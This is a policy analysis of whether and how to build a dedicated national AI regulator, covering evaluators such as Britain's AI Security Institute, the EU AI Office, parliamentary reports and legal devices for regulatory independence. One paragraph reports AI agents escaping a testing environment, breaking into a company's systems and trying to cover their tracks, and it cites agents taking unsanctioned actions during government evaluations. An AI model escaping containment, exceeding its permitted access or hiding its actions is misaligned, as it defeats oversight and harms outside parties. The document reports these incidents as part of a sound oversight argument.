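# Designing a National AI Regulator: Independent Leadership, Legal Powers and Expert Teams for Testing High-Risk AI

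## What an AI regulator is, and who does parts of its work today

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to compel those who build, sell or use artificial intelligence to comply, by issuing rules, giving orders or imposing penalties. Few countries have created one. Most governments have added AI to the duties of ministries, data protection authorities and the supervisors of particular industries, and some have also set up institutes that test advanced AI models but have no authority over the companies that build them. A body's name does not reliably indicate its powers, since an "office" may be able to fine a company millions of euros and an "institute" in a prime minister's own department may be unable to compel anyone.

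It helps to classify any such body by whether it can demand access to a model that a company would rather keep private, whether it can set rules that companies must follow, and whether it can stop a model's release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, can do all of this within its own field. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can issue recalls or withdraw a product's authorization. These legal powers make the FDA a regulator of AI in medicine, even though Congress created it long before AI existed. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six AI governance arrangements and gave the FDA the top rating for accountability, though the ratings are one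 analyst's judgment.

Four other kinds of body do work that resembles a regulator's.

| Kind of body | Can it demand access? | Can it set binding rules? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with full powers | Yes | Yes, within its statute | Yes |
| Evaluator | No, companies grant access | No | No |
| Standards body | No | Only if a law or contract adopts its standards | No |
| Industry self-regulatory body | Only from members | Only for members | Only if members have agreed to it |
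| Coordinating office in a ministry | No | No, it advises ministers | No |

An evaluator tests AI systems and reports its findings, but someone else must decide whether to act on them. A standards body writes technical specifications, which can later acquire legal weight. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, a company that follows a "harmonized" standard is legally presumed to comply once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. No such standard yet existed for general-purpose models at the end of July 2026, when the survey in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) closed.

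Self-regulatory bodies vary more. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, develops safety practices for its members, and a member who dislikes them can leave. Most American stockbrokers, however, must belong to FINRA, a private body that can fine or expel them and is overseen by a government commission. The coordinating office is the easiest to recognize. Britain's new AI Taskforce, whose creation the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July, drives the government's overall AI strategy from the centre. It steers departments and does not supervise companies.

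### What there is to regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier purely by capability, with no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Lawmakers usually want a fixed threshold. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

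A developer first trains a model by feeding it very large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. These stages determine most of what the model can do. For example, Schwab and colleagues write that whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, and that the result carries over to every product built on the model.

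The developer next tests the model and often uses it internally, where staff may write software or run experiments with it before any customer sees it. Serious incidents can happen at this stage. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, describes how agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026. Once online, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to cover their tracks. Schwab and colleagues cite similar trouble in government testing, with nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs at Britain's AI Security Institute. A check that begins only when a company is ready to sell would come too late for any of these incidents.

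Public release takes two main forms. A company can keep the model closed, running it on its own computers and letting customers reach it through an app or a paid connection, so it can still change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the model's parameters, known as weights, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Open models are also not far behind closed ones in ability. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

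After release, other organizations build the model into their own systems. Each system is a separate deployment and can have problems that testing the model alone would not reveal. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes using a frontier model rented by the tool's maker. Even if the model has passed every test for dangerous abilities, the tool may still leave an allergy out of a letter. The fault could lie in the toolmaker's instructions to the model, the records the hospital supplies, or a doctor's habit of signing letters without reading them. If a police force uses the same model to summarize witness statements, the people at risk and the errors that matter are different.

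A weak model can do serious harm in a high-stakes setting. COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is far simpler than any frontier model. Rost cites research that found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and a ProPublica investigation that found it falsely marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not require changes to the software and let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing, but it required written warnings and forbade judges to treat the score as decisive.

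Few laws clearly distinguish models from systems. Among the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' survey, only the EU separates the two in binding law. Elsewhere it can be unclear whether a rule applies to the company that trained a model, the hospital that uses it, or both.

### The main bodies in December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known evaluator. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test models before and after release for dangerous capabilities and for ways around the developers' safeguards. In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up the institute's parent ministry and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. AISI has no statutory mandate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points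 out that the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

With that goodwill, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government. But a company can refuse testing, or release a model despite the testers' concerns. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report that calls for new statutory powers, states that "AISI is not a regulator". Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content,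 but Rough found that the government had not used this power by mid-October.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate. In June 2025 the department reorganized the US AI Safety Institute, which the previous administration had created, and renamed it CAISI. Executive decisions created CAISI, which has no founding statute. It combines two of the roles in the table, since it evaluates models under agreements with developers and helps write voluntary standards. It cannot order a company to submit a model or to hold one back. The Commerce Department's power to restrict exports belongs to a different bureau.

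The EU AI Office comes much closer to a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which established it by a decision of January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which it does through the Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' survey, only the EU has a body that can act on its findings. However, developers do not need a license from the Office before they release a model, and the Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes.

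National authorities supervise most uses of AI in Europe, and Spain was early to create a new one. A royal decree of August 2023 gave the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) its statute, and the agency answers to the ministry for digital transformation. It mainly supervises AI systems in use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act allows national authorities of this type to demand documents and to order unlawful systems off the market. In March 2025 the Spanish government approved a draft law that sets out penalties and divides the work between AESIA and other bodies, including the data protection agency. The Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. AESIA can therefore act on a Spanish employer's faulty recruitment tool, but it must rely on the Commission if the fault comes from a defect in the underlying model.

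South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, makes an existing ministry, the Ministry of Science and ICT, the responsible authority. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them, so it qualifies as a regulator, but its fines are small (at most 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars) and it must also promote the industry. South Korea has no system of approval before release. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its implementing decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. A separate Korean AI safety institute runs tests but has no enforcement powers.

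### How rare dedicated regulators are

The survey by Schwab and colleagues is the fullest count of such bodies outside the two countries that dominate AI development. The researchers chose nineteen countries and territories plus the EU. None of them hosts a company that had trained a frontier model, by published estimates of computing power, but each has some influence over how others deploy such models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, a team of five searched official gazettes, statute databases and guidance from ministries and regulators, and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI, and 101 passed.

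The team extracted from these every provision on the assessment of large-scale risks, the evaluation of models and systems, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had examined. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The documents name 144 bodies with some part in governing AI. Ministries and departments make up the largest group, with 53, followed by 33 regulators of particular sectors. The researchers class only nine as dedicated AI regulators. Five of these, AISI and the Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, have no enforcement powers, so they are evaluators by the definition used here. The survey found enforcement powers in just four bodies created specifically for AI: the EU AI Office, two authorities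 in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Older institutions hold much of the enforcement power, since 48 percent of all the bodies can enforce rules of some kind. But they often lack the new institutes' technical capacity to examine a model.

The organization being evaluated usually does the testing itself. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in Korea, impose an evaluation duty on the company that built the model. The great majority of the provisions name a type of test without specifying what result would count as a failure.

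These figures describe texts, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even where the law does not require it. The survey also leaves out the United States, China and defense, and it counts a body only if one of the 101 documents names it. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

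A second study, by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, used a different method and had similar results. It scored the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 percent had a reasonably stable capacity to control deployment.

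## Whether a country needs a dedicated AI regulator

Britain has at least thirteen regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ofcom, for instance, regulates broadcasting and online platforms, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Each oversees the use of AI in its own field. The government defends this arrangement, but two parliamentary committees found it inadequate in autumn 2026.

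The case for a dedicated AI regulator rests on four claims. General-purpose models work in every sector, so no single sector's regulator sees all of a model's effects. Few people can test these models well, so a country should bring them together. Companies that voluntarily give access to their models can withdraw it. And someone must have the authority to act when a public tester and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

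The claims about sectors and expertise support having a central body of experts, but an evaluator such as AISI could fill that role. Parliament could give an existing regulator the legal powers that the claims about access and disagreement support. The case for a new regulator therefore depends on all of these claims together.

### General-purpose models and sector regulators

Until recently, most AI in public services performed one task, such as matching two photographs of a face. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain that regulators could keep up with such tools because developers had to define the task, collect examples with known right answers, and measure how often the tool got them wrong. The same measurements show whether a tool fails more often for one ethnic group than another. A police force therefore buys a tool whose weaknesses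 are at least partly known, and a study of that tool in one force helps predict how it will perform in another.

A general-purpose model has no set task, so a police officer can have it summarize a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk by writing a prompt, and nobody has to measure an error rate first. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of these models. They also want a national body with the safety expertise, independence and authority to produce the missing evidence and decide when deployment is responsible.

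Defenders of the existing system reply that sector regulators know the harms in their own fields. A financial regulator understands how bad mortgage advice can hurt a family, which a team of machine learning specialists may not. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* still endorsed the sectoral approach in May 2024. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds defended it again in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). Part of Relins and Birks's own argument also supports this approach, because if results from one setting transfer poorly to another, a central laboratory cannot certify a model for every hospital ward and bank branch.

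However, a regulator can understand a harm and still have no power over its source. In February 2026 Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary committee that their powers over AI cover only particular uses and deployments. Computer Weekly reported that none of them can refuse a new AI product or approve one in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison supports checks before sale better than it supports a single regulator for all uses of AI, because a medicines regulator approves a drug for named conditions and a general-purpose model has no such list. The sectoral system leaves a gap in oversight of the models themselves. There is a strong case for a dedicated regulator to fill that gap, but a much weaker one for it to take over the supervision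 of hospitals and banks.

### Scarce expertise and the risk of capture

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). If they were divided equally among thirteen regulators, each would have about eight. AISI's budget is £80 million a year, which Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, contrasted in a speech with annual world spending on AI of more than £2 trillion (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Thirteen separate laboratories would compete with one another and with AI companies for the same few recruits.

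A single AI regulator gives companies one target for capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. The House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) described developers of open and closed models racing each other, with each side seeking rules that suited it, and urged the government to guard against capture. A company that wants lenient treatment from thirteen regulators has to persuade all of them, but with a single regulator it has to persuade only one.

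A regulator with eight specialists, or none, may have to accept a developer's account of its own model, which makes it dependent on the industry even without lobbying. A country can pool its testers in a dedicated AI regulator and keep its other regulators. If the health regulator can see the test results and publicly disagree with the AI regulator, others are more likely to notice when the AI regulator is too lenient with a company. There are too few dedicated AI regulators to show from experience whether a shortage of testers is a greater danger than the extra risk of industry capture. On the available evidence, the shortage is certain, while the extra risk of capture is a possibility that good rules on funding and staffing could reduce.

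### Access, and who decides in a disagreement

Companies have withheld models from AISI more than once. In 2024, members of parliament complained that the institute could not get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the previous November's international summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its next models.

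By 12 October the government had regained some access, after talks with the companies and the US government to "retain access". The only model that Narayan named as under evaluation was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The episode shows that diplomacy can restore voluntary access, but also that Britain could lose access without having passed any law and needed US help to get it back.

A new agency would be a slow remedy. The EU AI Office existed for two and a half years before its enforcement powers began. Some of that time was a deliberate transition period for companies, but several generations of models were released before the powers took effect. A British regulator would need a statute, a budget, a head and a staff. Companies might also cooperate less with AISI while they waited to see what replaced it.

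Parliament could avoid much of the delay by first passing a short act that requires developers to give AISI access, and designing a full regulator later. The government has shown that it can draft new powers quickly. On 12 October Narayan said that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are still to follow. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it.

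Under the present arrangement, a company can release a model even after testers with access to it find a serious fault. The company knows the model better than anyone else, but it also earns money from the release and does not bear most of the harm if its decision is wrong. This is the strongest reason for a regulator of some kind, because testers cannot stop a release without authority, however skilled they are.

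One worry about a national AI regulator is that its mistakes would affect every sector. If a health regulator wrongly bans a useful tool, banks can still use it, but if an AI regulator wrongly blocks a model, every British user loses it at once, including security teams that rely on it to find weaknesses before attackers do. The regulator may also be slow to admit its error, because people harmed by a missing product are harder to identify than those harmed by a dangerous one.

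A developer's mistake spreads the same way a regulator's does, because one model supplies so many products. Without a regulator that can give orders, the company always makes the decisions that affect the whole country. The danger of error is a good reason to make a regulator's orders narrow, temporary and open to court review, but a weaker reason to give it no power to issue them.

### The promised law and the two committee reports

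Britain came close to settling by law whether it needs a dedicated AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply a set of shared principles, with legislation to come later. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

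The bill was delayed repeatedly. By November 2025, it was expected in mid-2026, according to the Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). That date also passed, and the plan lapsed. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported Narayan's explanation that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

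John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said the minister was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner. Even a true ban on training in Britain would not affect models trained abroad. According to Breese, Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the developer Stability AI in Britain but dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place there.

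The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after more than a year of work that included ten hearings and over 70 written submissions. Its main concern was harm to people's rights from systems already in use. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated it. Powerful developers could pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems, even when those organizations were less able to prevent the harm.

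The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said he wanted a single body to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The report's 20 recommendations also include due diligence duties for both developers and users, and a ban on systems that claim to infer people's emotions. Ministers had two months to reply (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). They missed the deadline and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

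The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered them, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. The committee published its report on 18 November. It is mostly about frontier models and names ten gaps in Britain's defenses:

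- no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
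- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

A new regulator would not fill all of these gaps. Parliament or ministers would have to define acceptable harm, the courts could handle much of liability, and employment law could protect whistleblowers. The other seven gaps require a body that can compel developers to act, which AISI cannot do.

The two committees differ on who should set policy. Sobel would give that job to the regulator, whose work would cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the employer that uses it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would leave decisions about acceptable risk to a government accountable to Parliament. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation on which AISI has relied. That is a reason to keep any new regulator separate from AISI, since a company may speak more freely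 to testers who cannot fine it. Separation would reduce a company's reasons to be guarded but not remove them, because the regulator would still need AISI's results.

### The problem of models built abroad

In a BBC interview on 6 December, Reynolds gave the government's main objection, that Britain would be worse off if it legislated and lost access to frontier models as a result. He opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release and said that no one country could pass such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, adds that officials also fear AISI might lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

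One fear is that British hospitals, banks and businesses could not use the best models, and a separate fear is that British testers could not examine them early. Both are reasonable. The companies that build most of the leading models are in the United States and China, largely beyond the reach of British courts. A developer could leave Britain out of a launch and lose only a small part of its revenue. British firms would then fall behind competitors elsewhere, and British defenders would lack tools that attackers might still obtain.

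Countries can pass laws requiring companies that build AI models to evaluate them, as the EU and South Korea have done. It is harder to tell how the companies will respond. The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI. GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared the dates each model became available in the United States, the EU and Britain, and used public sources to judge the likely reason for any difference.

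Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation, so Reynolds is right that rules can affect access. But most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, especially over training on personal data, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities at the time. EU users waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could build on the model from the first day.

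The rate of delays has also fallen over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply. This suggests that how promptly and clearly a regulator answers companies matters as much as the wording of the duty.

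Smith cites the 7 percent figure as evidence that regulation already keeps frontier models from Britain, but it does not support a prediction about compulsory testing. It mostly reflects a different kind of law, and the data end before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The study shows that large companies have usually adapted to European rules rather than leave the market. It also points to a risk that Britain cannot remove by regulating less. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026, one of which had been widely available, and GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

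Britain has some leverage of its own. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country. Most product regulation works this way. A foreign carmaker, for example, must meet British standards to sell cars in Britain. But Britain has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a company has less reason to run an extra set of tests for the British market. Britain also can't use market access to control a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download for free.

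The government is also an important customer. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programs have used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the computer code of 18 departments. Ministers could buy only from developers that submit their models to AISI. This might not require a new statute, and a supplier that refused would lose a prominent client. But the departments would lose that supplier's tool, so the threat is credible only where another developer can supply something nearly as good.

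AISI's skill gives companies a reason to cooperate, because its testers find flaws that the companies have missed. Metreweli wants developers to routinely give independent researchers access to models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. But September's refusals show that AISI's skill does not always persuade companies to cooperate. A company in a hurry, or one that can get similar testing at home, may decide that it does not need the British institute.

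Joint action would help most with the problem Reynolds describes, since a developer cannot easily abandon many markets at once. The government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement would reach nearly all the leading developers, but either country could block or weaken it. A smaller group could start sooner. For example, if Britain and the EU accepted each other's test results, a company would face one set of tests for a market of over 500 million people.

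The government is acting in at least one field without waiting for an agreement. Smith says its October amendment would allow it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalize them if they refuse. The powers would apply where a model is a critical supplier to an essential service such as an energy company. Ministers therefore accept that Britain can impose duties on a foreign developer when the risk is high enough, so their objection to a general duty is a matter of degree. The evidence so far supports caution about how demanding that duty should be more than it supports having no duty.

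### One fault in hospitals and banks

Suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model, and the new version tends to omit exceptions when summarizing long documents. A hospital uses the model to summarize prescribing guidance, and one summary leaves out the lower dose for patients with kidney disease. A bank's mortgage assistant, which another firm built on the same model, leaves out the charge for early repayment. Each organization notices a few errors and assumes its own software is to blame.

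With sector regulators alone, the health regulators learn about the problem at the hospital and the Financial Conduct Authority learns about the one at the bank. They are good at judging what has gone wrong. The hospital must stop using the tool immediately because a wrong dose can kill a patient within days, whereas the bank can correct its summaries and refund its customers. But the health regulators have no reason to ask about mortgages, so it could take months for anyone to connect the cases. Even then, neither side has general authority over the developer. A 2023 act creates a partial exception in finance by allowing the Treasury to designate a critical supplier and bring it under the financial regulators' direct oversight, but that would not help the hospital.

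A single regulator for all uses of AI would receive both reports and could order the developer to correct the model. It would be more likely to spot the common cause, provided hospitals and banks had to report such errors. However, it would need to employ doctors and mortgage specialists to judge how urgent each case was, or else ask the regulators it had replaced. It might also withdraw the model everywhere, including from users for whom an imperfect summary is a minor nuisance.

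Under the third arrangement, a central testing body serves the sector regulators. Its staff run the old and new versions of the model on the same documents, confirm that the update caused the fault, and warn both regulators. The hospital stops using the tool and the bank checks its summaries. Britain could build something like this quickly by expanding AISI's role. It may be the best of the three arrangements while the developer cooperates. But if the developer disputes the finding or refuses to supply the old version, the testers can only publish their concerns, and other hospitals and banks would go on buying products with the same fault.

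The best arrangement for this case pairs the central testing body with a regulator that can demand access and incident reports from developers and order them to correct the model. Sector regulators would keep their authority over how hospitals and banks use it. The new regulator would need fewer staff than the body Sobel proposed and would duplicate less of what others already do. It would work best on a closed model, which the developer can correct for every customer at once. If the faulty model were open-weight, copies would remain on hospital and bank computers whatever the developer did, and the sector regulators would have to get them switched off one organization at a time.

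## Keeping the regulator's leadership independent of government

A regulator that can order a developer to correct a model or hold it back will sometimes make decisions that ministers dislike. Ministers may want a model released because a successful domestic company built it, or restricted because it has embarrassed them. If they can dismiss the head of the regulator at will, the head has a reason to weigh their wishes alongside the test results.

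A regulator's formal independence is the protection from outside direction that the law gives it, while its actual independence is how far it makes decisions in practice without direction from politicians or companies. Gilardi and Maggetti, in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, place every agency somewhere between full autonomy and full dependence, and argue that statutes influence its position but don't determine it. Britain's AISI, for example, has almost no formal independence, because it has no statute and sits in the Cabinet Office. Its testers may still work without interference, but only as long as ministers allow it.

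A government can make its promise to keep unsafe AI models off the market more believable by giving the decision to someone whom ministers cannot easily replace. A developer that expects ministers to give way has less reason to fix a model's faults before release. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, borrows an example of the same problem from the economists Kydland and Prescott. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. People who doubt the announcement build houses anyway, and the government then pays for the defenses.

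### Legal devices and the pressure each one blocks

A minister who alone chooses the regulator's head can pick someone compliant, and protections that apply after the appointment will then do little good. Requiring parliament's consent makes this harder. In Gilardi's independence index, which runs from 0 to 1, appointment by one or two ministers scores 0, appointment by parliament 0.5, and appointment by a mix of parliament and government 0.75.

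A fixed term prevents a new government from routinely installing its own candidate. If the term is longer than the electoral cycle, the head will usually serve under more than one government. But a head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please ministers as the first ends. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found that politicians who wanted a new direction most often got it by declining to reappoint the head. Portugal's government, for instance, did not reappoint the chairman of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he argued with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities. If the head can serve only one term, ministers cannot use reappointment to influence the head's decisions.

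Removal protection means ministers can dismiss the regulator's head only for stated reasons, such as misconduct. It prevents them from threatening dismissal over an unwelcome decision, provided a court can check whether the stated reason is real. Ministers can still press the head to resign. In January 2025, Marcus Bokkerink stepped down as chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority after ministers made clear they wanted a change, and nobody had to prove a ground for dismissal. The ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth.

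If a board runs the regulator and its members' terms end in different years, a government must replace several people to change the regulator's course, and a member who disagrees can make government pressure public. A single head cannot blame colleagues for a bad decision and can act faster, which matters a great deal when the regulator may have to stop a release within hours. A statute can give a board-run regulator some of that speed by letting its head issue a temporary order alone and requiring the board to confirm it.

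Ministers can also control the regulator without removing its head, by dictating its decisions. A ban on ministerial instructions in individual cases prevents this. Ministers may still set general policy but may not tell the regulator what to decide about one company's model. The ban is easier to enforce if the regulator must record and publish every contact with ministers about a pending case.

A government can weaken a regulator by cutting its budget, even if it leaves the regulator's head in place. Hanretty and Koop mention a director-general of Denmark's environment agency who resigned because he believed the government wanted to deprive environmental work of funds. A budget that parliament sets for several years offers some protection. Fees from industry offer more, but they make the regulator dependent on industry for money.

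A minister whose approval is required for each publication can suppress an embarrassing finding. A legal right to publish prevents this, and it matters most for an evaluator, because publishing is its only way to put pressure on a developer.

### Evidence on whether the devices work

Gilardi scored 106 regulators of telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment in seventeen West European countries. He used questionnaires to ask officials about the rules in their regulators' statutes, then averaged five equally weighted parts: the position of the head, the position of the board, relations with government and parliament, control over money and organization, and the extent of the regulator's powers.

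About a fifth of the cases scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself, as South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT does for AI. The highest score was 0.83. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high on average as those responsible for medicines, food and the environment. Gilardi's explanation is that governments have more need to make believable promises when they want private investment than when they are protecting consumers. A regulator of AI safety resembles the medicines and food group, so a government that followed past practice would give it fairly weak protection.

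The index describes only what the law provides. To see whether the law makes a difference, Hanretty and Koop collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in the same countries. They used two signs of political control. The first was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. The second was turnover, calculated as one divided by the average tenure in years, so a regulator whose heads stay for five years scores 0.2. They put both on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher number means more actual independence.

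Formal independence did predict actual independence once the researchers allowed for other differences between countries, but the effect was modest. Their estimates imply that moving from the least to the most protected regulator in the sample would raise actual independence by about one point, compared with a gap of almost 2.25 points between the financial markets regulators of Greece and Germany. The rule of law, meaning how far a society respects its courts and laws in general, mattered about twice as much as formal independence. Regulators also tended to be more independent where a government needs the agreement of more parties or institutions before it can act.

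There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Without the adjustments, formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Gilardi's findings suggest a partial explanation, since countries where a government needs many others' agreement gave their regulators less formal protection, perhaps because they needed it less. The link also weakened when Hanretty and Koop looked for new chief executives within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, and was then no longer statistically significant even at the lenient 10 percent level.

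Length of service is also an imperfect measure, because a head may last for decades by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads who had served at least twelve years and found no sign that this was common. Eighteen of them worked at regulators where no change of government had ever led to a quick replacement of the head. The study covers only established democracies, and it does not test whether independent regulators make better decisions.

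Such indices also do not give all the devices equal weight. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), Hanretty and Koop examined 175 agencies worldwide and criticized how earlier indices combined their items. They left out the method of appointment because it did not fit the pattern of the other rules. Appointments can still matter, but parliamentary approval of the head is a poor guide to the statute's other rules.

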